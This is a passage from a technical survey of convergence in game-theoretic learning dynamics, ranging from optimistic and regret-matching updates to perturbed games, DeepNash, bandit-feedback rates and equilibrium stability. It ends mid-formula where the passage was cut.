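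*On Separation Between Best-Iterate, Random-Iterate, and Last-Iterate Convergence* (Cai, Farina and colleagues, 2025) covers two weaker forms of convergence, which measure the duality gap in the best round so far and in a randomly chosen round. In two-by-two games with a completely mixed equilibrium, the smallest gap in the first T rounds of optimistic exponential weights is at most of order T^(−1/6), whatever the game. Lazarsfeld, Barakat and colleagues improved this to about T^(−1/2). But the average gap over the rounds, which is the expected gap in a random round, can be as large as order 1/log T, because stretches with a large gap take up a large share of the rounds. In the example above, the gap exceeds 0.1 in about two fifths of the first 5,100 rounds.

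The good rounds help only a player who can recognise them. A small gap also does not guarantee that the strategies are near equilibrium. For any T, Lazarsfeld, Barakat and colleagues construct a two-by-two game in which the strategies stay at least ⅓ away from equilibrium in total variation distance throughout the first T rounds.

### Playing the average in every round

The average strategies of optimistic exponential weights converge quickly even in games where play itself does not. The regret of each player is at most

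(ln d)/η + η Σ_t (change in its payoff vector)² − (1/4η) Σ_t (change in its strategy)²

where d is its number of actions. One player's payoff vector changes only because the other's strategy does. With two players and η ≤ ½, the negative terms cancel the positive ones when the two regrets are added. The summed regret stays below a constant, and the gap of the averages falls like 1/T.

Cai, Luo and colleagues turn this into a last-iterate guarantee by having the players play their averages. Each player runs optimistic exponential weights privately, but in round t it plays the average of its first t private strategies. Because everyone does this, the payoff vector that a player observes is the average of the vectors that the private strategies would have produced. The player can recover the latest one:

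v_t = t · (observed vector in round t) − (v_1 + … + v_{t−1})

For example, suppose the column player in matching pennies has a private strategy of Heads with probability 0.8 in round 1 and 0.4 in round 2. It plays 0.8 in round 1 and the average, 0.6, in round 2. The row player observes payoffs for Heads of 0.6 and 0.2 and computes 2 × 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.2, which is what Heads would have earned against 0.4. The private run therefore proceeds exactly as if the players had played their private strategies.

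When each player has d actions and payoffs lie between 0 and 1, the strategies played in every round T have a gap of at most 4(ln d)/T. With 1,000 actions each, the gap is below 0.1 after about 280 rounds, whereas Freund and Schapire's bound for the averages of plain exponential weights gives about 11,000. The method also works for zero-sum polymatrix games, and *Efficient Uncoupled Learning Dynamics with Õ(T^{-1/4}) Last-Iterate Convergence in Bilinear Saddle-Point Problems* (Maiti, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adapts it to bandit feedback.

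This rule does not forget, since it gives the first round as much weight as the latest. Forgetting is therefore necessary only within the family that Cai, Kroer and colleagues studied, although the title of their paper is more general. The method works only if every player uses it. If an opponent plays something else, the errors in the recovered vectors can grow with t. Cai, Luo and colleagues suggest that players track their regret and switch to an ordinary no-regret rule if their regret grows faster than log T. The method also requires payoffs that are linear in the opponents' strategies, so it does not extend to general convex–concave problems, where optimistic gradient play still converges.

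### Unequal steps

The theorems so far assume that both players use the same step size, but in the game xy the step sizes can differ. If the players use steps η_x and η_y, measuring x in units of √η_x and y in units of √η_y gives the equal-step update with step √(η_x η_y). Convergence therefore depends only on the product η_x η_y, and the update converges as long as this product is below 1/3.

Hadiji and Sachs prove a similar result for optimistic exponential weights in zero-sum games. If the largest payoff has absolute value 1 and η_x η_y ≤ 1/6, play that starts with every action at positive probability converges to an equilibrium. They assume that the update has finitely many fixed points. These include every pure profile, since exponential weights cannot move from one, so the proof must also show that play doesn't converge to a fixed point that is not an equilibrium.

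In matching pennies, the condition allows equal steps of up to 0.41, compared with 0.06 in the theorem of Wei and colleagues. Near the equilibrium the true limit is 0.58, as in the game xy. The condition also allows one player to use a step of 0.01 and the other a step of 10.

Hadiji and Sachs also vary the strength of the forecast. When the players add only a fraction m of the latest change in the payoff vector, the squared distance to equilibrium in the game xy changes by a factor of about 1 + (1 − 2m)η² for small steps, so the distance shrinks only if m exceeds ½. They prove the corresponding result for completely mixed equilibria of zero-sum games, which are unstable for m ≤ ½.

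### Regret matching

The programs that solved heads-up limit hold'em poker used a different family of rules, which need no step size. In regret matching, a player keeps a running total for each action of how much more that action would have earned than the player actually earned. The player then chooses each action with probability proportional to its total, treating negative totals as zero. With totals of 3, −4 and 1, the probabilities are ¾, 0 and ¼. A variant, regret matching⁺, also stores negative totals as zero. If the second action then starts to do well, regret matching⁺ plays it immediately, whereas regret matching doesn't play it until its total rises from −4 to above zero.

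Regret matching⁺ performs much better in practice than regret matching, although the two have similar regret guarantees. Cai, Kroer and colleagues see this as further evidence that forgetting helps, since regret matching corresponds to follow-the-regularised-leader and regret matching⁺ to gradient play, which forgets. But forgetting is not enough for last-iterate convergence, which both regret matching⁺ and its version with a forecast fail to achieve in a game where each player has three actions.

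In 2025, Zhang and others proposed a version of regret matching that combines extragradient steps with a correction that makes it independent of the payoffs' scale. Its last iterate converged exponentially fast in their experiments, but they could not explain why. Li and Huang (2026), in *Why Last-Iterate Scale-Invariant Regret Matching Converges Linearly?*, traced this to the length N of the vector of totals. The effective step size is 1/N, and N never decreases, so the step size never increases.

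Li and Huang show that N² is at most a constant times the total squared distance between the players' trial and actual strategies, and that this total is at most a constant times N. Together, these bounds keep N bounded, so the step size settles at a positive value. They conclude that play converges to a single equilibrium in every zero-sum matrix game, even one with several equilibria.

The exponential rate holds only near the equilibrium, which must be unique. It also requires ησ < 1, where η is the final step size and σ is the largest singular value of a matrix. This matrix holds the payoffs of the actions used at equilibrium, with the value of the game subtracted from each. Extragradient with payoff σxy has the same condition, because each step multiplies the squared distance to equilibrium by 1 − (ησ)² + (ησ)⁴, which is below 1 only if ησ < 1. The proof does not guarantee that the final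 step size meets this condition. Li and Huang could determine the limit numerically in 184 of 216 random games, and the condition held in all 184. The predicted rate matched the observed one, with a median ratio of 1.000.

### Taking turns

Poker programs usually also let the players update in turn, so that the second player responds to the first player's new strategy. In the game xy, plain gradient steps become

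x_{t+1} = x_t − ηy_t and y_{t+1} = y_t + ηx_{t+1}

These steps keep x² + y² − ηxy constant. Taking turns stops play from drifting outward but doesn't pull it toward equilibrium, so play cycles around an ellipse forever.

Alternating updates improve the players' average strategies. When players alternate, each strategy meets two of the opponent's, one from before the opponent's update, which the player already knows when choosing, and one from after it. Tao and Zheng (2026), in *Optimal Alternating Regret for Online Learning and Games*, study a form of regret that counts both meetings. They modify exponential weights to favour actions that do well against the known strategy. With d actions and payoffs between −1 and 1, this regret never exceeds 8 ln d, however long play lasts and whatever the opponent does. With ordinary exponential weights, the worst-case regret after T rounds is at least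 of order T^(1/3).

If both players in a zero-sum game use the modified rule, the gap of their average strategies falls like (ln d)/T. The theorem does not cover the last iterate. The last iterate can converge under alternating updates if the rule itself has a damping effect, and Li and Huang report that Nguyen and others proved such convergence in 2026 for alternating versions of scale-invariant regret matching.

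### The results side by side

All the rows below are for zero-sum games in which players observe full payoff vectors. The constants in the "exponential" rates depend on the game, while those in the other rates depend only on the number of actions and the size of the payoffs.

| Update | Assumptions | Last iterate | Year and source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic gradient | convex–concave payoff, ηL < 1/3 | converges, no rate | 1980, Popov |
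| Optimistic gradient | bilinear payoff, unrestricted strategies, invertible matrix | exponential | 2018, *Interaction Matters* |
| Optimistic exponential weights | unique equilibrium, small step | converges, no rate | 2018, *Last-Iterate Convergence* |
| Optimistic gradient | any matrix game | exponential | 2020, Wei and colleagues |
| Optimistic exponential weights | unique equilibrium | exponential | 2020, Wei and colleagues |
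| Extragradient and optimistic gradient | any matrix game | 1/√T | 2022, Cai, Oikonomou and Zheng |
| Optimistic follow-the-regularised-leader, including exponential weights | constant step | no rate that holds for all games | 2024, Cai, Kroer and colleagues |
| Playing the averages of optimistic exponential weights | all players use it; also polymatrix games | (log d)/T | 2025, Cai, Luo and colleagues |
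| Optimistic exponential weights | ηL < 1/3, several equilibria allowed | converges, no rate | 2026, Orabona |
| Optimistic exponential weights, unequal steps | η_x η_y ≤ 1/6 for payoffs up to 1, finitely many fixed points | converges, no rate | 2026, Hadiji and Sachs |
| Scale-invariant extragradient regret matching | any matrix game | converges; exponential near a unique equilibrium under a step condition | 2026, Li and Huang |
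| Alternating modified exponential weights | two players | no guarantee; averages (log d)/T | 2026, Tao and Zheng |

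## 2020 to 2026: learning from noisy payoffs, and perturbing the game

Optimistic updates bring play to equilibrium when each player observes its exact payoff vector, which depends on the opponent's mixed strategy. In an ordinary repeated game, players see only the actions drawn from that strategy, and sometimes only their own payoff. Muthukumar, Phade and Sahai (2020), in *On the Impossibility of Convergence of Mixed Strategies with Optimal No-Regret Learning*, call the first setting "telepathic" and prove that outside it a broad class of no-regret rules, including optimistic ones, cannot converge to a mixed equilibrium.

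### Why sampling noise keeps learners moving

Suppose the column player in matching pennies plays its equilibrium strategy, tossing a fair coin in every round. The row player sees the coins and uses exponential weights with step size 1/√t, which keeps regret of order √t. In each round Heads earns the row player 2 more or 2 less than Tails, so after t rounds the total difference is about 2√t · Z, where Z is a standard normal variable. Multiplying by the step size cancels the √t and gives log-odds of 2Z, so the row player's strategy keeps fluctuating. Even in late rounds, its probability of Heads lies outside the range 0.3 to 0.7 about two thirds of the time. A "telepathic" row player, which sees the column player's probabilities instead of the coins, would find that both actions have an expected payoff of zero and would stay at ½.

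A rule that reacts more slowly would avoid this, but it would have too much regret. If the column player switches to Heads after t fair tosses, a row player whose regret must stay below c√t has to move well towards Heads within a constant multiple of √t rounds. By then the record contains an excess of Heads of order √t. A fair coin produces an excess of that size by chance with a probability that does not shrink as t grows, so a player who looks only at frequencies cannot tell chance from a real change.

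Muthukumar and colleagues prove this for all 2 × 2 games whose only equilibria are completely mixed, whether or not they are zero-sum. They assume that each player's rule has three properties:

1. Its regret is at most of order √t against any opponent.
2. The strategy in round t depends only on t and on how often the opponent has used each action.
3. In any given round, the strategy moves in one direction as that frequency rises.

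If both players use such rules, their mixed strategies cannot converge to the equilibrium with probability one. The proof assumes that the column player converges. That player's actions are still random, so their frequencies keep fluctuating by about 1/√t, which prevents the row player from converging.

Optimism does not help here, because counting the last observation twice changes the totals by a bounded amount, which is negligible next to fluctuations of order √t. The result also extends to many rules that adapt their step size to past play. Muthukumar and colleagues conjecture that the third assumption is unnecessary, and in the 2024 journal version they report partial evidence that the second can be relaxed too. The assumption on regret matters more, because a rule whose regret may grow like t^r, with r above ½, need only react to an excess of order t^r, which chance alone rarely produces.

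### Adding friction to the game

The usual remedy is to change the payoffs slightly. Give each player a bonus of τ times the entropy of its strategy, −Σ_a x(a) ln x(a), so that it earns a little for spreading its probability. In effect, the payoff of action a becomes v(a) − τ ln x(a). In matching pennies, let X and Y be the row and column players' log-odds of Heads. Replicator dynamics on the new payoffs is

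dX/dt = 2(2q − 1) − τX

dY/dt = 2(1 − 2p) − τY

Near the equilibrium, p is about ½ + X/4 and q is about ½ + Y/4, so dX/dt = Y − τX and dY/dt = −X − τY. The eigenvalues are −τ ± i. Without the bonus they are ±i, and play circles the equilibrium forever. With τ = 0.1, the distance to equilibrium halves every 6.9 units of time, or about once per cycle. The bonus makes a player's payoffs depend on its own strategy, which puts −τ on the diagonal of the Jacobian, so the eigenvalues no longer have to add up to zero.

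The bonus also works in discrete time. Plain exponential weights with step size η now multiplies the squared distance by (1 − ητ)² + η² each round, which is below 1 if η < 2τ/(1 + τ²), or about 0.198 for τ = 0.1. Far from equilibrium, the relative entropy between the perturbed equilibrium and current play is a Lyapunov function in every zero-sum game. The original payoffs cancel out of its rate of change, as they do without the bonus, and the entropy terms make it fall at a rate of at least τ.

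A perturbed zero-sum game has exactly one equilibrium, at which every player gives each action a probability proportional to exp(v(a)/τ). This is a quantal response equilibrium, a concept Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced in 1995 to describe people who sometimes choose worse actions, but less often than better ones. In matching pennies it coincides with the Nash equilibrium. If the row player wins 2 instead of 1 when both coins show Heads, the Nash equilibrium is p = q = 0.4, while the perturbed equilibrium is p = 0.449 and q = 0.380 for τ = 0.5, and p = 0.409 and q = 0.393 for τ = 0.1. The gap between the two equilibria is roughly proportional to τ.

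This friction works better than optimism under noise. Suppose that in the game xy, each player's observation carries independent noise of variance σ² in every round. Optimistic gradient steps reduce the squared distance to equilibrium by a fraction of about η² per round, while the noise adds about 2η²σ². The two effects balance at a squared distance of 2σ², so smaller steps do not bring the players closer. If each player instead takes plain gradient steps with a penalty of ½τ times the square of its own number, the squared distance falls by a fraction of about 2ητ per round. The balance is then near ησ²/τ, which shrinks with the step size. With τ = 0.1 and η = 0.01, it is about 0.1σ².

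To reach the Nash equilibrium itself, players can shrink τ over time, but this also weakens the friction. Alternatively, they can keep τ fixed and move the point towards which the perturbation pulls them.

### Moving the anchor, and DeepNash

*From Poincaré Recurrence to Convergence in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) extends the recurrence results to sequential games with hidden information, such as poker. It also uses a moving perturbation to build algorithms that converge exactly to a Nash equilibrium. Each player has a reference strategy r, and the payoff of action a becomes v(a) − τ ln(x(a)/r(a)). The players learn until play settles, adopt the resulting strategies as their new references, and repeat.

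*Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the procedure on matching pennies with τ = 0.2 and a deliberately bad start, with both references playing Heads with probability 0.999. Play settles at p = 0.90 and q = 0.26. Continuing the calculation gives (0.47, 0.39), (0.48, 0.50) and (0.50, 0.50) as the next three rest points.

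The method converges quickly because each change of reference amounts to a proximal step. At a rest point, a player's log-odds equal those of its reference plus 1/τ times the payoff advantage at the rest point. This is exponential weights with step size 1/τ, except that it uses the payoffs from the strategies after the update. With τ = 0.2, the step size is 5, and near equilibrium each change of reference divides the distance to equilibrium by √26 (about 5.1). The players carry out this step by ordinary learning in the perturbed game.

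DeepMind's program DeepNash applies this scheme to the board game Stratego. Each side secretly places 40 pieces of different strengths and tries to capture the opponent's flag, and a piece's type stays hidden until it meets another piece. The game has about 10⁵³⁵ states, compared with 10³⁶⁰ for Go. A player faces 10⁶⁶ possible placements at the start, compared with about a thousand pairs of cards in poker. The search methods that worked for poker require reasoning about the opponent's hidden information, which is infeasible on this scale, so DeepNash does not search. A neural network chooses its moves and learns only by playing against itself, with the perturbed rewards and a reference strategy that changes gradually from one stage to the next. The network gives every move some probability, so Perolat and colleagues had to remove very unlikely moves late in training and during play to prevent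 occasional blunders.

In April 2022 DeepNash played 50 ranked matches against strong human players on the Gravon games platform and won 42, which put it third in both the platform's 2022 ranking and its all-time ranking. It also won more than 97% of its games against existing Stratego programs, without having trained against any of them. These results show that the method produces very strong play, but not how close the program is to equilibrium. Measuring that requires a best response to the program, which Perolat and colleagues consider intractable to compute in Stratego.

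Researchers use similar methods to train language models on people's preferences between answers. Cai and colleagues note that this can be modelled as a two-player zero-sum game. The players are two models answering the same prompt, and each model's payoff depends on how likely people are to prefer its answer. Preferences may be circular, as in rock-paper-scissors, so that no single score can rank the answers. At equilibrium, people prefer no other model's answers to the equilibrium model's more than half the time. Networks are hard to average, so developers need the last iterate to converge.

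### Rates under noise, and friction without a bonus

Perturbation also gives convergence rates when players see noisy versions of their full payoff vectors. Cai and colleagues report that Abe and others proved a rate of T^(−1/10) for zero-sum games in 2024 and improved it to T^(−1/7) in 2025. With exact payoffs, players reach an ε-equilibrium in about (1/ε) log(1/ε) rounds if τ is proportional to the target accuracy ε, but they must fix ε in advance and the guarantee holds only at the end. If τ shrinks over time instead, the guarantee covers every round, but the proven rate drops to about T^(−1/4).

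Zhang and Stella (2026), in *Teaching an Old Dynamics New Tricks*, avoid choosing τ and a schedule for the reference by reviving an older rule, Brown–von Neumann–Nash dynamics. Let e(a) be the amount by which action a's payoff exceeds the player's current average, or zero if it does not. Then

dx(a)/dt = e(a) − x(a) Σ_b e(b)

An action gains probability in proportion to its excess payoff, even if the player has never used it, and all probabilities shrink by a common factor to keep their sum at one. Replicator dynamics can never bring back an action that has probability zero. The quantity Γ = ½ Σ_a e(a)², summed over both players, is a Lyapunov function in zero-sum games. It is zero exactly at equilibrium, and in continuous time it falls fast enough for the duality gap to shrink like 1/t.

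The rule has friction of its own, but this fades near the equilibrium. In matching pennies with a = p − ½ and b = q − ½, the dynamics near the equilibrium are approximately

da/dt = b − 4a|b| and db/dt = −a − 4b|a|

The linear part is a pure rotation, and the rest pulls play inwards at a percentage rate proportional to its distance from the equilibrium. Halving the distance takes about 6 units of time from 0.1 and about 59 from 0.01. With the entropy bonus at τ = 0.1, halving takes 6.9 units from either point.

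In discrete time with decreasing steps, Zhang and Stella prove that Γ falls like t^(−2/3), so the most a player could gain by deviating falls like t^(−1/3). With noisy payoffs, they prove only that play ends up in a region around equilibrium whose size depends on the noise. The rule keeps positive excesses and discards negative ones, so noise makes actions that are no better than average look attractive, and averaging over many rounds does not remove this bias. The region is large. With two actions and noise of standard deviation 0.1, the bound allows a player to gain up to about 0.38 by deviating. In their experiments on a rock-paper-scissors game whose payoffs kept changing, the rule stayed closer to equilibrium than perturbed replicator dynamics, which oscillated widely. Having no schedule helps in such a game, because a reference strategy learned under the old payoffs pulls play in the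 wrong direction.

Some games need no perturbation for learning to converge. *Last-Iterate Guarantees for Learning in Co-coercive Games* (Chandak, Tamizholi and Bambos, 2026) studies co-coercive games with continuous actions, such as one in which two players choose numbers x and y and earn −½x² − xy and −½y² − xy. In these games, plain gradient steps converge to the set of equilibria despite persistent noise, and the expected squared length of the payoff gradients falls at a rate of about t^(−1/3). Matching pennies is not co-coercive.

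### Seeing only one's own payoff

Under bandit feedback, players must estimate their payoff vectors from the payoffs of the actions they play, and in the results below they do not see the opponent's actions either. *Uncoupled and Convergent Learning in Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with Bandit Feedback* (Cai, Wei and colleagues, 2023) gave the first convergence rate for the strategies being played in this setting. Its rule is exponential weights with estimated payoffs, an entropy bonus of weight t^(−1/8) and a step size of t^(−5/8), and it keeps every action's probability above a small floor that falls over time. The equilibrium of the game with the entropy bonus is within order t^(−1/8) of a Nash equilibrium, measured by the duality gap, and moves towards it slowly enough for the players to follow. With high probability, the duality gap of the players' strategies falls like t^(−1/8),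 a bound that holds in every round. With different settings, the gap falls like t^(−1/6) in expectation.

The impossibility theorem does not apply because the proven regret against an arbitrary opponent is of order t^(7/8), far above √t. The bonus keeps reducing old payoff differences, and the random swings in strategy die out because the step size shrinks faster than the bonus.

In 2025, Cai, Luo and colleagues improved the high-probability rate to t^(−1/5) by adapting their method of playing the average. Recovering the private payoff vectors magnifies any error in the observations, so the players hold their strategies nearly fixed for longer and longer phases and estimate the payoffs from all the rounds in each phase.

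### Near equilibrium there is little to learn

Under bandit feedback, the best possible convergence rate for the average strategies is t^(−1/2), and it was unclear whether the strategies played in each round could converge as fast. In *The Harder Path*, Fiegel, Menard and colleagues (2025) proved that they cannot, using a game in which the row player pays the column player 1 with the following probabilities and 0 otherwise.

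| | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ⅔ − ε | ⅓ + ε |
| 2 | ⅓ | ⅔ |

The column player's equilibrium strategy is an even mix, whatever ε is. The row player should choose action 1 with probability 1/(2 − 6ε), which is 0.59 if ε = 0.05 and 0.43 if ε = −0.05. A row player who knows the size of ε but not its sign must learn the sign, because no single strategy is good in both games.

If the column player plays the even mix, both of the row player's actions cost ½ on average, whichever game it is in. Its payoffs then contain no information about the sign. If the column player chooses action 1 with probability ½ + δ, the row player's action 1 costs

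½ + δ/3 − 2δε

so the two games differ by 4δ|ε| in the cost of that action. With |ε| = 0.05, the difference is 0.1 if the column player always plays action 1, but only 0.01 if δ = 0.05. Detecting a difference that is ten times smaller takes about a hundred times as many rounds.

The t^(−1/4) rate follows from this. To tell the two games apart, the row player needs enough rounds t that tδ²ε² is at least some constant. If the gap must be below f in every round, the column player must keep δ at most of order f. The row player must also detect any ε of order f, since its own gap would otherwise be too large. With δ and ε both of order f, the condition becomes tf⁴ ≥ constant, so f cannot fall faster than t^(−1/4). If only the averages have to converge, the column player can keep δ at ½, and the same condition gives a rate of t^(−1/2).

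The bound depends on how the gap is measured, because players can alternate between careful play and rare, informative experiments. If the square root of the expected squared gap must be at most f, they can play far from equilibrium with probability f². This gives them no more information than always playing f away from it, so the bound is again t^(−1/4). If only the expected gap must be at most f, they can experiment with probability f, and the bound falls to t^(−1/3).

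These bounds assume that the row player never sees the column player's actions. If players could see each other's actions, they could estimate the whole payoff table and play its equilibrium. This would restore the t^(−1/2) rate as long as they kept using every action often enough.

### Matching the bound

Fiegel and colleagues describe an algorithm based directly on this argument. In round t, both players experiment with probability t^(−1/2), which means taking a step of a standard bandit no-regret rule. Otherwise both play the average strategies that this rule has produced so far. By round 10,000 they have experimented about 200 times, and they now experiment in about one round out of a hundred. The algorithm matches the mean-square bound up to logarithmic factors, and a different experimentation rate matches the t^(−1/3) bound. But the players must experiment in the same rounds, so they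 need a shared random number from the start. They also still have to compute averages, which last-iterate methods are meant to avoid.

Their other algorithm uses an entropy perturbation. Each player first mixes its strategy slightly with a fixed reference, then takes an ordinary exponential-weights step with the estimated payoffs. Fiegel and colleagues note that Munos and others proposed a similar two-step method in 2023. After t rounds, play is within about 1/(τ√t) of the perturbed equilibrium, which is itself about τ away from a Nash equilibrium. Over T rounds, the best compromise between these two errors is τ of order T^(−1/4). The players must therefore know T, and the guarantee is weak until close to the end. With a million rounds, it guarantees nothing for roughly the first thousand. Restarting with longer horizons fixes this, but the players again need a shared random number to switch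 between old and new runs at the same time.

Fiegel, Ménard and colleagues (2026) removed both requirements in *Optimal last-iterate convergence in matrix games with bandit feedback using the log-barrier* by replacing the entropy with the log-barrier, −Σ_a ln x(a), which grows without limit as any probability approaches zero. If an action with probability x loses 1, the estimate of its loss is 1/x. In the geometry that the penalty induces, the resulting update has size 1/√x with entropy, so rare actions occasionally cause large jumps. With the log-barrier, the update has size 1, however small x is.

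The proof also changed, because with entropy Fiegel and colleagues could not show that play keeps up with the perturbed equilibrium as τ shrinks, especially if the Nash equilibrium leaves some actions unused. They now track how far the perturbed payoffs are from making the current strategies optimal, so they don't need to locate the moving equilibrium. With high probability, the gap is of order t^(−1/4) in every round, up to a logarithmic factor. They did not compute the constants, but expect them to be large in theory and reasonable in practice.

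The table compares the rates for zero-sum matrix games under bandit feedback. The last column gives the number of rounds after which each rate would reach 0.1 if all constants and logarithmic factors were 1.

| Year and source | Guarantee for the strategies played | Rate | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, Cai and colleagues | high probability | t^(−1/8) | 10⁸ |
| 2023, Cai and colleagues | expected gap | t^(−1/6) | 10⁶ |
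| 2025, Cai and colleagues | high probability | t^(−1/5) | 10⁵ |
| 2025, Fiegel and colleagues | mean square, with shared random number | t^(−1/4) | 10⁴ |
| 2025, Fiegel and colleagues | expected gap, with shared random number | t^(−1/3) | 10³ |
| 2026, Fiegel and colleagues | high probability | t^(−1/4) | 10⁴ |

In February 2026 Maiti and colleagues also obtained a rate of t^(−1/4) with high probability, for players who choose points from arbitrary bounded convex sets. This setting covers continuous decisions such as prices or routes. The best earlier rate for it was t^(−1/6), which held only in expectation. The new rate is not comparable with those in the table, because the players observe the exact expected payoff of their chosen strategies, without the randomness of drawing actions.

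Each player repeatedly plays either its current average strategy or that strategy shifted very slightly towards a random test point. The player estimates what the test point would have earned by subtracting the two payoffs and dividing by the size of the shift. Dividing by such a small number would normally magnify the noise, but the only noise comes from the opponent's equally small shifts, so the estimate remains accurate while both players stay near equilibrium. Phase n lasts about n³ rounds and leaves a gap of order 1/n. The first n phases take about n⁴ rounds in total, so the gap after t rounds is of order t^(−1/4).

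## 2018 to 2026: which equilibria attract learners in general games

The convergence results of the last three sections mostly depend on zero-sum payoffs. Other games can have several equilibria, and learners may reach different ones depending on where they start. This section therefore covers which equilibria attract learners who start nearby. An equilibrium is asymptotically stable if learners who start close enough to it stay close and converge to it.

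Under follow-the-regularised-leader, a Nash equilibrium is asymptotically stable exactly when it is strict. Earlier work had shown that strict equilibria are asymptotically stable. Flokas, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and colleagues (2020), in *No-Regret Learning and Mixed Nash Equilibria*, proved in continuous time that no other equilibria are, for any number of players. They assume that every action not played in the equilibrium earns strictly less than the actions that are played, which is true in almost all games.

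### Why mixed equilibria do not attract

The proof follows cumulative payoffs instead of strategies. In the coordination game, let X and Y be the row and column players' log-odds of A. Under replicator dynamics,

dX/dt = 4q − 1

dY/dt = 4p − 1

The speed of X depends only on Y, and the speed of Y only on X. A patch of starting points in the (X, Y) plane therefore keeps its area as it moves, as in the recurrence proof for zero-sum games. Ethan Akin found a version of this for replicator dynamics in 1980. Flokas and colleagues prove it for every game and every penalty.

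The mixed equilibrium, p = q = ¼, lies at X = Y = −1.10. If it were asymptotically stable, a small patch of nearby points that excludes it would stay in a bounded region and keep its area as it moved. By Poincaré's recurrence theorem, almost all of those points would return to the patch infinitely often, so they could not converge to the equilibrium. The same argument works for any completely mixed equilibrium in any game.

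This argument does not work for strict equilibria, because (A, A) lies at infinity in the (X, Y) plane. For example, consider the starting points with X and Y between 2 and 3, where p and q are between 0.88 and 0.95. After five units of time this patch still has area 1, but it has moved to around X = Y = 17, where each player chooses B with probability below one in ten million, so the corresponding strategies have shrunk towards (A, A).

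When an equilibrium mixes over only some of the actions, the proof depends on the penalty. With the logarithmic penalty, an action that starts at probability zero stays there. Players who start without the unused actions are therefore in effect playing a smaller game in which the equilibrium is completely mixed, so the argument applies. With the quadratic penalty, players who start near the equilibrium drop the unused actions in finite time. If the unused actions have payoffs at least c lower than the others, and the slope of the penalty differs by at most G between actions, players have dropped them by time 2G/c.

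### Why strict equilibria attract

In the coordination game, A earns the row player 4q − 1 more than B and the column player 4p − 1 more. Both margins are at least 1 while p and q are at least ½. Under replicator dynamics, the log-odds of A then rise at a rate of at least 1, so p and q also rise and the margins stay at or above 1. The odds of B therefore shrink at least as fast as e^(−t). With the quadratic penalty, players who start at p = q = ½ reach (A, A) itself at time 0.55.

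The same reasoning works at every strict equilibrium. Each player's best action has a higher payoff than any other action by at least some margin m, and because payoffs change continuously, it is still better by at least m/2 when play is close enough to the equilibrium.

The margin also protects learners from noise. *Survival of the strictest* extends the equivalence to play in rounds with noisy or bandit feedback. Suppose the players of the coordination game see only each other's sampled actions and use exponential weights. The row player's log-odds of A then rise by 3η when the column player chooses A and fall by η when it chooses B. If q = 0.95, they rise by 2.8η on average. An unlucky run of samples can still push play away from the equilibrium, but for any probability below 1, play converges with at least that probability if it starts close enough to the equilibrium. The step sizes must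 have an infinite sum, so that the margin's cumulative effect is unbounded, but their squares must have a finite sum, so that the total noise stays bounded.

The same equilibria are stable whether players see full payoff vectors or only their own payoffs.

Noise makes it easier to prove that the mixed equilibrium is unstable. There, the row player's log-odds change by 3η with probability ¼ and by −η with probability ¾. The average change is zero, but each actual change is not, so play jumps out of any neighbourhood smaller than the step. A single jump does not prevent play from converging later as the steps shrink. *The impact of uncertainty on regularized learning in games* rules out such convergence for follow-the-regularised-leader in continuous time with noise, by showing that if play has a positive chance of converging to a point, that point is a pure Nash equilibrium.

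The instability results are consistent with optimistic updates converging to mixed equilibria in zero-sum games with exact payoffs. Optimism damps the rotation of play in those games. Near the mixed equilibrium of the coordination game, however, play moves away in a straight line, and optimistic players leave it too. Other rules with extra memory can stabilise some mixed equilibria outside zero-sum games.

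### Sets of actions that attract

Learners may settle on a subset of their actions even in a game with no strict equilibrium. Boone and Mertikopoulos call a collection of action sets, one for each player, closed under better replies if each action outside a player's set earns less than every action inside it whenever the other players stay within their sets. For example, suppose each player in matching pennies also has a third action that always earns −2. Heads and Tails then form a closed collection, because each earns at least −1 against either of them.

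"The equivalence of dynamic and strategic stability under regularized learning in games" (Boone and Mertikopoulos, 2023) studies players who maximize their cumulative payoff minus a penalty. Take a collection of actions for each player, and call it closed if a player always loses by switching to an action outside it while the others play within it. The paper proves that the set of strategies using only these actions is asymptotically stable, with probability as close to 1 as desired, exactly when the collection is closed. A closed collection with one action per player is a strict equilibrium. The theorem covers penalties such as the logarithmic one, optimistic variants and bandit feedback. With a constant step size, exponential weights approaches a closed collection exponentially fast, while learning with the quadratic penalty reaches it in a finite number of rounds.

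Every game has at least one minimal closed collection, and no minimal one contains a strictly dominated action. This improves on the no-regret condition. In Viossat and Zapechelnyuk's example, the minimal closed collections are the strict equilibria (A, A) and (C, C), which leave out the dominated actions B and D. The theorem does not describe how play moves within a collection, and in the extended matching pennies play may cycle for ever.

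### Stability under at least one rule

The results above fix a family of rules. *A Note on Learnable Nash Equilibrium* (Du, 2026) uses a weaker test, in which an equilibrium is learnable if it is asymptotically stable under at least one rule that always moves towards higher payoff. The paper studies symmetric two-player games played within a single population whose members meet at random, where x is the share of the population using each action. The rule must vary smoothly enough with x, never lower the expected payoff against the current population, and stop at every Nash equilibrium.

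With one population, the payoff vector depends on the learners' own strategy, so mixed equilibria can be stable even under replicator dynamics. Suppose players earn 1 if their actions differ and 0 if they match. If more than half the population uses A, then B earns more, and the share of A falls back to ½. Two separate learners in the same game move away from the even mix until one always plays A and the other always plays B.

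The index of an equilibrium, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1974, nearly settles which equilibria are learnable. Add a constant to the payoff matrix so that all entries are positive. If the equilibrium uses k actions, and A_k is the part of the matrix for those actions, then

index = (−1)^(k−1) · sign(det A_k)

For the coordination game, adding 1 gives the matrix [4 1; 1 2]. The pure equilibria have k = 1 and positive entries 4 and 2, so both have index +1. The mixed equilibrium has k = 2 and determinant 7, so its index is −1. Here, as in almost every game, the indices add up to +1, so there is one more equilibrium of index +1 than of index −1. In the game that rewards mismatches, the matrix becomes [1 2; 2 1], with determinant −3, so the even mix has index +1.

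Demichelis and Ritzberger proved in 2003 that in almost all games a learnable equilibrium has index +1. The proof is short for the coordination game. If the share of A is ¼ + y, then A earns 4y more than B, so any rule that raises payoffs moves y further from 0 and cannot return to the mixed equilibrium, where y = 0.

Josef Hofbauer stated in 2003 that the converse also holds for almost all two-player games, but never published a proof. Du proved it in June 2026 for symmetric games. With three actions, a small displacement from a completely mixed equilibrium has two coordinates, y, and it creates payoff differences By for some matrix B = [a b; c d]. Moving straight along By may lead away from the equilibrium, so Du's rule turns the direction of movement:

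dy/dt = αBy + βJBy

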